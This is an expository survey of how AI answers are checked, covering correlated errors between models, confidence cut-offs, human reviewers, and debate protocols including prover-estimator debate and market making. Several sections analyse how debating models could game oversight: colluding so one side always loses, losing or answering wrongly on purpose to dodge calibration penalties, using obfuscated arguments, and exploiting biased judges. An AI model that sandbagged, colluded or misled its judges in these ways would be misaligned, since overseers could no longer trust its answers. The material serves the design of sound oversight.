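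Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this correlation for 15 open-weight models. With one type of probe, it averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At the error rates above, 2.9% of false claims would get through with a reviewer from the same family and 2.2% with one from a different family. Choosing a different family would therefore remove less than a quarter of the shared errors, leaving over four times as many as there would be if the models' errors were independent.

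In the tests, both models in a pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% of the time when they came from different families. With another type of probe, the different-family pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

Checking for contradictions reveals some of the errors two models share, without an answer key. If both models accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must share an error. If both accept only the false statement, the check misses the error. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims both models accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and about 0.65 on new ones.

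Adding more reviewers helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At a correlation of 0.391, adding more judges can't raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if the judges had been equally accurate and independent.

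The answer key in that study was the majority opinion of 100 people on sentences that are often ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But models also make the same mistakes on exam questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

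Agreement between models may remain misleading even as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Agreement can also be misleading on long agent tasks. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether coding agents would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

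### Evidence from the world

A test run or a document can expose an error that every model makes. For code, the software runs the program against tests, which requires a working environment and a good set of tests. Passing them is evidence of correctness, but its strength depends on how many faulty programs also pass. Suppose a patch has a 30% chance of being correct, and the tests pass every correct patch and 20% of faulty ones. After a pass, the chance that the patch is correct is

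0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%

If the tests passed only 2% of faulty patches, the chance would be 96%. A developer can estimate what share of faulty patches pass by running the tests on patches with known faults. It's safer if a different person or model writes the tests, because a model that misread the task may repeat the mistake in both the program and its tests.

For factual answers, the software can look up sources. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes systems that compose answers from a pre-approved set of sources and can refuse when the evidence is missing. A model can still answer wrongly after retrieving documents, as the untrained model did in the TruthRL experiments, so the check has to compare the answer with the retrieved passage. This check can't catch errors in the source.

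Computer-checked proofs give the strongest evidence. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, because they may not match the intended question, but does not have to read the proof.

Tests and searches take more resources than reading a confidence score, so Campos and colleagues suggest using signals that are easier to obtain to decide which answers need testing or searching. This requires a cut-off for when to run those checks.

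### A cut-off with a stated error rate

The RiskEval experiments used a threshold that assumed stated confidence was accurate. A risk-controlled threshold instead uses graded answers to find a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Conformal prediction, a related method, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a specified rate.

Shen's version works as follows:

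1. Grade the model's answers to 200 questions.
2. List the possible cut-offs and, for each, count the answers above it and the errors among them.
3. For each cut-off, calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off for which that probability is small enough, and send every answer below it to a person. If no cut-off passes, send them all.

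Suppose the limit is a 20% error rate, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of choosing a cut-off that exceeds it. With ten possible cut-offs, each gets a 0.5% allowance. At one cut-off, 100 answers remain and 10 are wrong. If the true error rate were 20%, 10 or fewer errors would occur 0.57% of the time, which is just above the allowance, so the cut-off fails. With 9 errors, the probability would be 0.23%, and the cut-off would pass. The observed error rate has to be far below the limit because 100 answers are a small sample.

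In Shen's experiments, only three of 22 combinations of model and question set had a cut-off that met the 20% limit, and none met a 10% limit. The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, could answer 43.6% of the misconception questions by itself, with an actual error rate of 14.2%.

The guarantee assumes that future questions are independent draws from the same population as the graded ones. When Shen chose cut-offs on science questions and applied them to the misconception questions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The method does not detect such failures, so developers need to grade new questions regularly and recalculate the cut-off when the subject or the model changes.

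### Which answers go to a person

When the costs are known, the developer can choose the cut-off that minimises total cost. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, L the cost of an error, r the cost of a review and s the share of errors the reviewer catches and corrects. A review saves s(1 − p)L on average, so it is worthwhile when

1 − p > r/(sL)

If an error costs $50, a review costs $4 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, a review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 4/(0.8 × 50) = 10%. Answers with less than a 90% chance of being right should therefore go to a human reviewer.

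Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Fifty have a 97% chance of being right, 30 have an 85% chance and 20 have a 60% chance, so about 14 are wrong. The table shows how the total cost depends on the confidence the software receives.

| Confidence for the three groups | Answers reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 95%, 92% (overconfident) | 0 | $700 |
| 86% for every answer | 100 | $540 |
| 97%, 85%, 60% (accurate) | 50 | $400 |

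With the overconfident scores, no answer falls below the cut-off for review, so every error gets through. Setting the confidence of every answer to the model's average accuracy makes the scores calibrated but sends every answer to review. The best result requires both calibration and discrimination.

It also requires an effective reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, reviewing the same 50 answers raises the total to $775, which is more than the total without review.

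### Reviewers who lean on the model

A reviewer who sees a fluent answer may stop relying on their own judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from an AI model, which the researchers had chosen because it was nearly always wrong on these questions.

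In one experiment, the option of asking the AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Across several experiments, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in groups with no money at stake. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some right answers they would otherwise have given.

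Money helped a little in one experiment, where some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among those with AI access, "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% and correct answers from 11% to 16%. Without the AI, people facing the same stakes declined to answer 41% of the questions. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically.

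These experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, so they don't show how well people perform with a typical assistant. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest of the six questions. The participants were also answering questions themselves, and someone whose job is to find errors might be more sceptical.

A medical trial suggests that the problem extends beyond film trivia. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave AI explanations to some of 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

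People can also underuse good advice. The University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes research in which advice improved people's performance less than it could have, because they paid too little attention to each adviser's competence and how reliable its confidence was. Telling reviewers to trust the model less could therefore make them reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

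A developer can test reviewers by mixing answers with known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch. The result is s in the routing formula. Adding answers known to be correct shows how often reviewers wrongly reject them. Reviewers may catch more errors if they write down their own answer before seeing the model's, though none of these studies tested this.

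## Scoring debates so that overconfidence costs the debater

A reviewer may accept a wrong answer because its flaw is hard to find. In a debate, a second model can win by pointing out the flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. What the organiser rewards determines whether debate also makes the models state their confidence honestly.

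### How debate works

In a debate, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the model that gave the most useful true information. Reinforcement learning trains both models to win this zero-sum game. The models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, a developer can use a model's first answer without running a debate.

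Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each reply narrows the dispute to a single point, so the judge doesn't need to compare everything about the two places. In theory, a judge limited to fast checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP from one model's evidence. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger that includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves.

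The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a judge that could see only six pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it, and 74.4% of the time without that rule.

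Results with language models are mixed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when the debaters and judge saw much the same material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later found a benefit on code and logic problems that the judge could read in full, but only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone.

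### Why a reward for winning isn't enough

A reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing ignores the confidence a debater states, just as a correctness-only reward does. If the judge can see that confidence or hear it in the debater's tone, the reward may encourage overconfidence. A debater that wins 50% of its debates when it admits doubt and 55% when it sounds certain gets more reward by sounding certain, however likely it is to be right.

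Irving and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question can't be settled. Both ideas rely on the judge to notice and punish overconfidence. The alternative is to score the stated confidence itself, with a penalty for overconfidence.

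### A scored bet on winning

The simplest way to penalize overconfidence in a debate is to have each debater give a probability for the verdict and to subtract a Brier penalty from its reward. The analysis below is derived from the scoring rule and is not a finding from the debate literature.

After the last speech, each debater privately states a probability q that it will win. The penalty is the Brier score of that bet. If the debater's true chance is p, it averages

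p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If both sides are equally likely to win a debate, a debater that states 75% confidence gets a penalty of 0.0625 when it wins and 0.5625 when it loses, for an average of 0.3125. Stating 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 either way, so 25 points of overconfidence add an average of 0.0625 per debate. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters, who averaged 83% confidence by the end, would have had a larger average penalty.

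This penalty can't be the whole reward, because it would encourage debaters to lose on purpose. Even an honest debater has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is highest in an even debate and zero when the outcome is certain. A debater can't guarantee a win against an equal opponent, but it can avoid the penalty by arguing badly enough to guarantee a loss and giving its chance of winning as 0%. Similarly, a model answering questions can avoid a calibration penalty by answering wrongly on purpose with low confidence.

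Adding a reward of 1 for winning removes the gain. The honest debater's expected reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so a better chance of winning always pays. This is the RLCR reward with winning in place of being right. A smaller bonus would not be enough. With a bonus of 0.5, the expected reward is p(p − 0.5), which is negative for any debater whose chance is below 50%, so such a debater would do better to lose on purpose and collect 0.

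| Chance of winning | Reward for winning only | Bet only | Winning plus bet | Both debaters' total, winning plus bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The combined reward gives a weak debater little reason to improve. Raising its chance of winning from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to its expected reward, compared with 0.05 under a reward for winning alone. A larger bonus for winning would help, but it would make the overconfidence penalty relatively smaller.

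That matters if the judge can see the bets. Suppose that, in an otherwise even debate, each 10 points of stated confidence above 50% raises a debater's chance of winning by 2 points. With a bonus of 1, the debater's best bet is about 67%, although its true chance is only 53%. With a bonus of 2, its best bet is 83%, although its true chance is 57%. The organiser should therefore hide the bets from the judge and remove statements such as "I am certain to win" from the speeches.

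### How two debaters could fix the result

The bet also changes the relationship between the debaters. With a reward for winning alone, the two rewards always add up to 1. With the bet, two honest debaters can expect a total of

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 in an even debate, 0.82 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 1 when both debaters know the result in advance. The game is no longer zero-sum, so debaters can gain by cooperating.

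If a developer trains both debaters on the sum of their rewards, they could learn a convention such as "the first speaker always loses". The first speaker would argue badly and put its chance of winning at 0%, and the second would put its own at 100%. Their bets would be perfectly calibrated, but the judge would learn nothing from the debate. A debater trained only on its own reward has less reason to follow this convention, since losing on purpose earns it 0 and competing honestly earns 0.25. But if the two took turns losing over many debates, and training rewarded the long-run total, each would average 0.5 per debate.

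The organiser can prevent this by subtracting the opponent's reward from each debater's own, so that the two results always sum to zero. Honest bets remain the best choice because a debater's bet doesn't change the amount subtracted. The expected reward becomes p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, so an extra percentage point of winning chance adds the same amount for a weak debater as for a strong one.

Subtracting the opponent's betting score creates a smaller problem. A debater now gains when its opponent bets badly, so it may hold back a strong argument until the opponent has bet. Collecting both bets at the same time, after the final speeches, removes the most obvious opportunity to do this.

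### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A bet on the overall result doesn't show which part of an argument the debater is overconfident about. Some debate formats deal with this by breaking a claim into parts. One model proposes the parts, the opponent chooses one to dispute, and they repeat the process until the remaining claim is simple enough to judge.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to defeat this format. Suppose x is the product of two very large prime numbers, and the dishonest debater claims that x is itself prime. It divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But finding a false one would require factoring x, which is infeasible. The honest debater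 has to pick a range to dispute, and it will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor and lose.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) address this by requiring the honest side only to give sensible probabilities for where the flaw might be, rather than to find it.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

One model, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

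1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
4. Software draws a true or false value for each part from those probabilities and works out whether the claim would then hold. The prover gains or loses points depending on the result.
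5. The prover chooses one part as the next claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The prover's gain in a round is

weight × direction × (outcome − estimator's probability)

The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so the game stays zero-sum.

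Suppose the estimator in the last round gives 90% to a part that the judge finds true only 60% of the time. The prover says "too high". It gains 0.9 when the judge finds the part false and loses 0.1 when the judge finds it true, so with a weight of 1 its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. If the estimator had said 60%, the prover would have gained nothing on average by saying either "too high" or "too low".

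This payoff is not a proper scoring rule by itself. If the prover always said "too high", the estimator would do best to report 0% for everything. Reporting honest probabilities is the estimator's best strategy only because the prover chooses "too high" or "too low" after seeing the estimate, and so can exploit any predictable error in either direction.

The earlier rounds check that the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. If it gives a claim 90% but its probabilities for the claim's parts imply only 60%, the prover can again bet on "too high" and expect to gain 0.3 times that round's weight. The weights grow each round so that the gain from finally exposing a false estimate outweighs the prover's earlier losses.

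The prover gains nothing from an obfuscated argument here. Suppose it offers ten parts that must all be true, and both models can determine that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can then assign each part a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a zero chance. Any part the prover chooses will be true about nine times in ten, which matches the estimate, so the prover has no error to bet on.

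### The theorem and what it assumes

In the same example, the protocol can give an honest prover little reward for correcting a large error. Suppose all ten parts are true, but the estimator still predicts that exactly one is false. Its probability for each part is only 10 percentage points too low, but it puts the probability that all ten are true at 0 instead of 1. The honest prover can expect to win only 0.1 by exposing the error in a part.

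Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. An argument whose ten parts must all hold has a ρ of 10. Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Reversing that conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

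The main theorem has two halves, for a debate with d levels of parts:

- If the prover can answer every part correctly and its argument has stability ρ, it can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that keeps the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

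A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one. So if the prover chooses its best strategy, given that the estimator will respond as well as it can, the prover correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, where ε is an error tolerance set by the developer. The second half of the theorem doesn't assume that arguments are stable, so a dishonest prover can't gain from a fragile one.

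The result about the prover's best strategy assumes that the prover knows the answers and that the argument is stable. Each assumption may fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the result guarantees 95% accuracy only if each assumption fails on no more than about one question in 400,000. The bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra part, so the prover can use only a few parts at a time.

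Stability also determines how much training the method needs. In a debate with five levels and ten parts per level, an estimator that picked parts at random would reach a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, a useful training signal appears after roughly 1,000 (4⁵) debates, but with ρ = 10 it takes about 100,000, which is no better than picking at random.

The June 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which the 2026 revision corrects. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of that first version, Barnes raises an objection that still applies. She had framed the problem as telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and this protocol rejects both when they are fragile. She doubts that it solves her original examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept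 that a true claim can lose if the prover knows only a fragile argument for it. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

### Attempts to train it

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on the hard questions that debate is meant to help answer.

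In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both the prover and the estimator. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of the human judge. They scored the estimator's probability for each part with the Brier rule, which directly penalized overconfidence. They updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth round.

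Calibration did not reliably improve. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator assigned every part a probability of nearly 50%, and the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The smallest prover barely changed from its starting point, and its average reward was mostly negative.

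Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because the theory's incentives don't turn into something ordinary training can learn. Their experiment can't rule out simpler explanations, since the models were small, the debates were shallow and the judges' labels were noisy. The prover also hardly changed, so it never tested the estimator, and the competition that the theorem relies on did not take place. They propose next steps that would show more, including first training the estimator alone until its calibration improves and checking that the judges agree with one another.

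Another experiment gave models a reward for correctness and a smaller one for their confidence in a cooperative debate, where they try to reach the right answer together. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that some models learned to stop discussing the others' reasoning and output only a final answer. The researchers had to add a rule encouraging the models to respond to each other. These two studies are the closest tests of a penalty for overconfidence in debate, and neither had debaters bet on winning.

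### Market making and peer prediction

A debater that loses on purpose is like a trader who can change the event they are betting on. Suppose a market puts the chance of an event at 70%, and a trader can lower the actual chance to 40%. The trader buys "no" shares at 30 cents, then lowers the chance, which makes each share worth 60 cents on average. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) uses this incentive by making arguments the only way to change the outcome.

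One model, the market maker, predicts the probability a person will assign to a claim after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the trader, gives the argument that will move this prediction furthest. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing, and the developer then keeps the market maker and discards the trader. If the market maker predicts 90% when a good objection would bring the person down to 50%, the trader is rewarded for raising it, which makes the overconfident prediction unstable.

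The trader must optimize only the reward for its next argument. If it is rewarded for the size of each change and plans ahead, it can get more reward by giving a misleading argument first. Moving the prediction straight from 70% to 40% yields 0.30, but moving it up to 90% and then down to 40% yields 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. Hubinger also notes that the person may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, in which case the market maker would learn to predict the person's mistaken belief.

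*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that used only prompts. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the last three predictions were within 20 points of each other. Compared with the model's first judgement, average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points for Qwen3 models across five sets of questions. For OpenAI's models, it rose by 1 to 3 points on four sets and fell by 1 on the fifth. The extra reasoning could explain some of these gains. The models weren't trained on the market's rewards, and the study measured accuracy rather than calibration, so it doesn't show whether the incentive reduces overconfidence.

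Peer prediction, an idea from economics for questions with no answer key, pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. The payments are designed so that each person does best by being honest if the others are honest. The weakness is that participants can also be rewarded for agreeing on answers that aren't honest. For example, if two models earn a point whenever their verdicts match, they can earn it every time by always saying "true". Models that make the same mistakes would also earn full marks for repeating them, which is a serious problem because current models have been found to make correlated errors.

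### What judge errors do to the scores

A bet on winning is a forecast of the judge's decision, so it equals confidence in the answer only if the judge is always right. Suppose the judge picks the correct side with probability j, and a debater's chance of being the correct side is t. Its chance of winning is

tj + (1 − t)(1 − j)

If the judge is right 70% of the time, a debater that is certain its answer is correct should bet 70% on winning, and one that is certain its answer is wrong should bet 30%. If the judge guesses at random, every calibrated bet is 50% and carries no information about the answer. A developer who knows the judge's accuracy can convert the bets back into confidence about the answer, as long as the judge's errors don't favour one side.

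Random errors also add noise to the scores. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asks judges for a probability instead of a verdict, so that a confusing debate can end in low confidence. The organiser could score bets against that probability. If the judge says 60%, a debater that predicted 60% would get no penalty, whereas its average penalty would be 0.24 if the same bet were scored against a verdict that goes its way 60% of the time. However, judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were still overconfident after a debate, especially when their confidence was above 80%, though they were better calibrated than after hearing a single AI adviser. Their Brier score after debates was 0.231, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

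Consistent bias in the judge does more damage than noise because it changes what the estimator learns. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of optimistic-sounding claims, true or not. An estimator that honestly gives such a claim 20% loses 0.7 on average when the prover bets that the estimate is too low. The estimator can avoid this loss by predicting the judge's verdict instead of the truth, but then it learns the judge's bias. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary pointed out that even this may fail, because a biased judge's verdicts may contradict one another. The prover can then choose parts on which any set of estimates must either differ from the judge's verdicts or be inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a major open problem, and Buhl and colleagues list good human input among the assumptions their safety argument needs.

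Arcadia Alignment, a research group, showed how a weak judge can mislead training. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each of ten programming problems, then selected the ones that a weaker model, acting as judge, rated highest. As selection became stronger, the judge accepted the selected solutions more often, but they were correct less often. Adding a critic that argued against each solution reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting for the most persuasive critic made no clear difference, although the samples were too small to detect a modest effect.

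*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky et al., 2026) found that debate did better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

The rule for choosing the winner can also make a verdict more informative. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett (2025) imagines a politician listening to two economists who each cite countries as examples. The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. This has nothing to do with economics, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that fits. If one country in five qualifies, an economist with ten examples has an 89% chance of having at least one that does, compared with 36% for an economist with two. The rule works only if the debaters can't invent examples.

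A developer can check whether the scores still reward correct answers by mixing questions with known answers into the debates and keeping those answers out of the training reward. If debaters win more often on these questions while their answers get worse, they are learning to exploit the judge. The developer should also compare the debaters' bets with both the known answers and the verdicts, because a debater can be perfectly calibrated in predicting a biased judge's verdicts and still be badly overconfident about the truth.

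## Letting debating models exchange confidence

Debate can also be cooperative. In multi-agent debate, several models, or copies of one model, answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. No model is assigned a side or has to persuade a judge. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one.

### Why discussion often does no better than a vote

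Debate between models is usually more accurate than a single answer, but most of that gain comes from taking a majority vote over several answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and compared a majority vote on the first answers with three forms of debate lasting two to five rounds.

| Model | One answer | Best form of debate | Majority vote |
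|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from one set of arithmetic problems, where the vote got 99% right and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two averages were almost equal. Llama's vote stays about two points ahead of its debate when the arithmetic set is excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent treats the other agents' answers as evidence and counts them. An agent's belief is like an urn with 6 green balls for the right answer and 4 red balls for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. Five such agents answer, and each then adds a matching ball to its urn for every answer, including its own.

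1. On average, three answers are right and two are wrong. The urn then has 9 green balls out of 15, which is still 60%.
2. If all five answers happen to be right, the urn has 11 green balls out of 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it has 7 out of 15, or 47%.
3. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, the chance of a right answer stays at exactly 60%.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Discussion moves the agents together, towards the truth in some debates and away from it in others, but it doesn't make them more accurate on average. If each of the five agents is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote raises accuracy to 68.3%. Voting after one round of discussion gives a slightly lower 67.5%, because discussion makes the agents more likely to be right or wrong together.

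In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy also stayed nearly flat from round to round. But the urn model leaves out the content of the arguments, and a good argument should persuade more agents than a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. Whenever one of the Qwen agents answered correctly, they kept that answer fixed, which raised accuracy to between 82% and 84%. This method requires the answer key and also preserves lucky guesses, so the gain debate could really achieve is smaller. A practical substitute that nudged agents towards the previous round's majority reached about 76%, still just below the vote's accuracy.

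A fair comparison also gives debate and voting the same number of model responses. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points on three sets of questions. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote over nine independent answers, and the vote won by 2.3 points on commonsense questions. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange.

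Teams of different models did better at overturning a wrong first-round majority. They did so 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

Money may be better spent on a larger model than on debate or voting. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a study in which no arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single response from the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. In that study, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting with the same amount of computing, but the difference was within the margin of error.

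### What confidence adds and how it goes wrong

Agents could do better than counting answers if they gave more weight to the ones more likely to be right. Suppose that for each answer, an agent adds a fraction of a ball equal to that answer's stated confidence. The table shows the result for the urn above when three answers are right and two are wrong.

| Confidence in the right answers | Confidence in the wrong answers | New chance of a right answer |
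|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 62.7% |
| 60% | 90% | 57.4% |

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that the average belief in the right answer rises when more confident answers are more often right. Sharing confidence has no effect if every agent is equally confident, and it pulls the group towards the wrong answer if the agents who are wrong are more confident than those who are right.

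For copies of one model, that condition concerns discrimination rather than calibration. Calibration matters more when the agents are different models. A model that gives 95% confidence on every answer and is right half the time will outweigh one that gives 70% and is right 70% of the time. Recalibration can correct this imbalance.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) paired two models on questions about cause and effect and found that a model changed its answer more often when its opponent was more confident. The model often became more confident after switching. This can help as well as harm. In 577 cases, discussion corrected a first speaker that had been wrong with more than 90% confidence.

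Discussion also tends to raise confidence, whether the final answer is right or wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that confidence rose by 10.5 points, to nearly 90%, in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared agents that debated with agents that revised their answers alone. On hard exam questions, a Qwen model that worked alone was 4.2 points more confident when right than when wrong, and debate reduced this gap to 1.4 points. In the worst case, a Ministral model averaged 98.1% confidence on mathematics problems but got 14.4% of them right.

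### ConfMAD: sharing recalibrated scores

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, built ConfMAD, a system that attaches a confidence score to every answer. They paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Both models answered independently and then spoke in turn for two rounds, with instructions to pay special attention to each other's scores. The scores came from either token probabilities or stated confidence, and ConfMAD recalibrated them before the other model saw them. The more confident model's final answer became the system's answer.

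The table averages their results over both pairs and four benchmarks, with Platt scaling as the recalibration method.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Better model of the pair, answering alone | 72.0% |
| Debate without confidence | 72.7% |
| Debate with token probabilities, raw | 74.4% |
| Debate with token probabilities, recalibrated | 76.0% |
| Debate with stated confidence, raw | 75.1% |
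| Debate with stated confidence, recalibrated | 76.3% |

Sharing raw scores gave more than half of the improvement over debate without confidence. In several cases, removing recalibration made no difference or helped slightly. For example, with stated confidence on competition mathematics, the Llama pair scored 73.0% with raw scores and 72.5% with recalibrated ones.

Lin and Hooi suggest that ties explain some of these cases, since a badly calibrated score does little damage when both agents report the same number. When the agents disagree, the result depends on which one has the higher score, and recalibration doesn't always change that.

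Recalibrating confidence scores can have a large effect. GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 scored 80.1% on MMLU with raw token probabilities and 83.5% with recalibrated ones. Lin and Hooi looked at disagreements in which one agent was right and the agents' confidence scores differed. After the first exchange, the right agent had the higher score in 27% of these cases with raw scores and 58% with recalibrated ones.

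Part of ConfMAD's gain may come from how it picks the final answer. Without confidence scores, the software settled disagreements between the two agents at random, and almost any useful score would do better than that. But the individual agents also improved. For example, Llama's own final accuracy on a set of reasoning puzzles rose from 69.3% to 75.0%. The study didn't compare ConfMAD with a vote over repeated answers.

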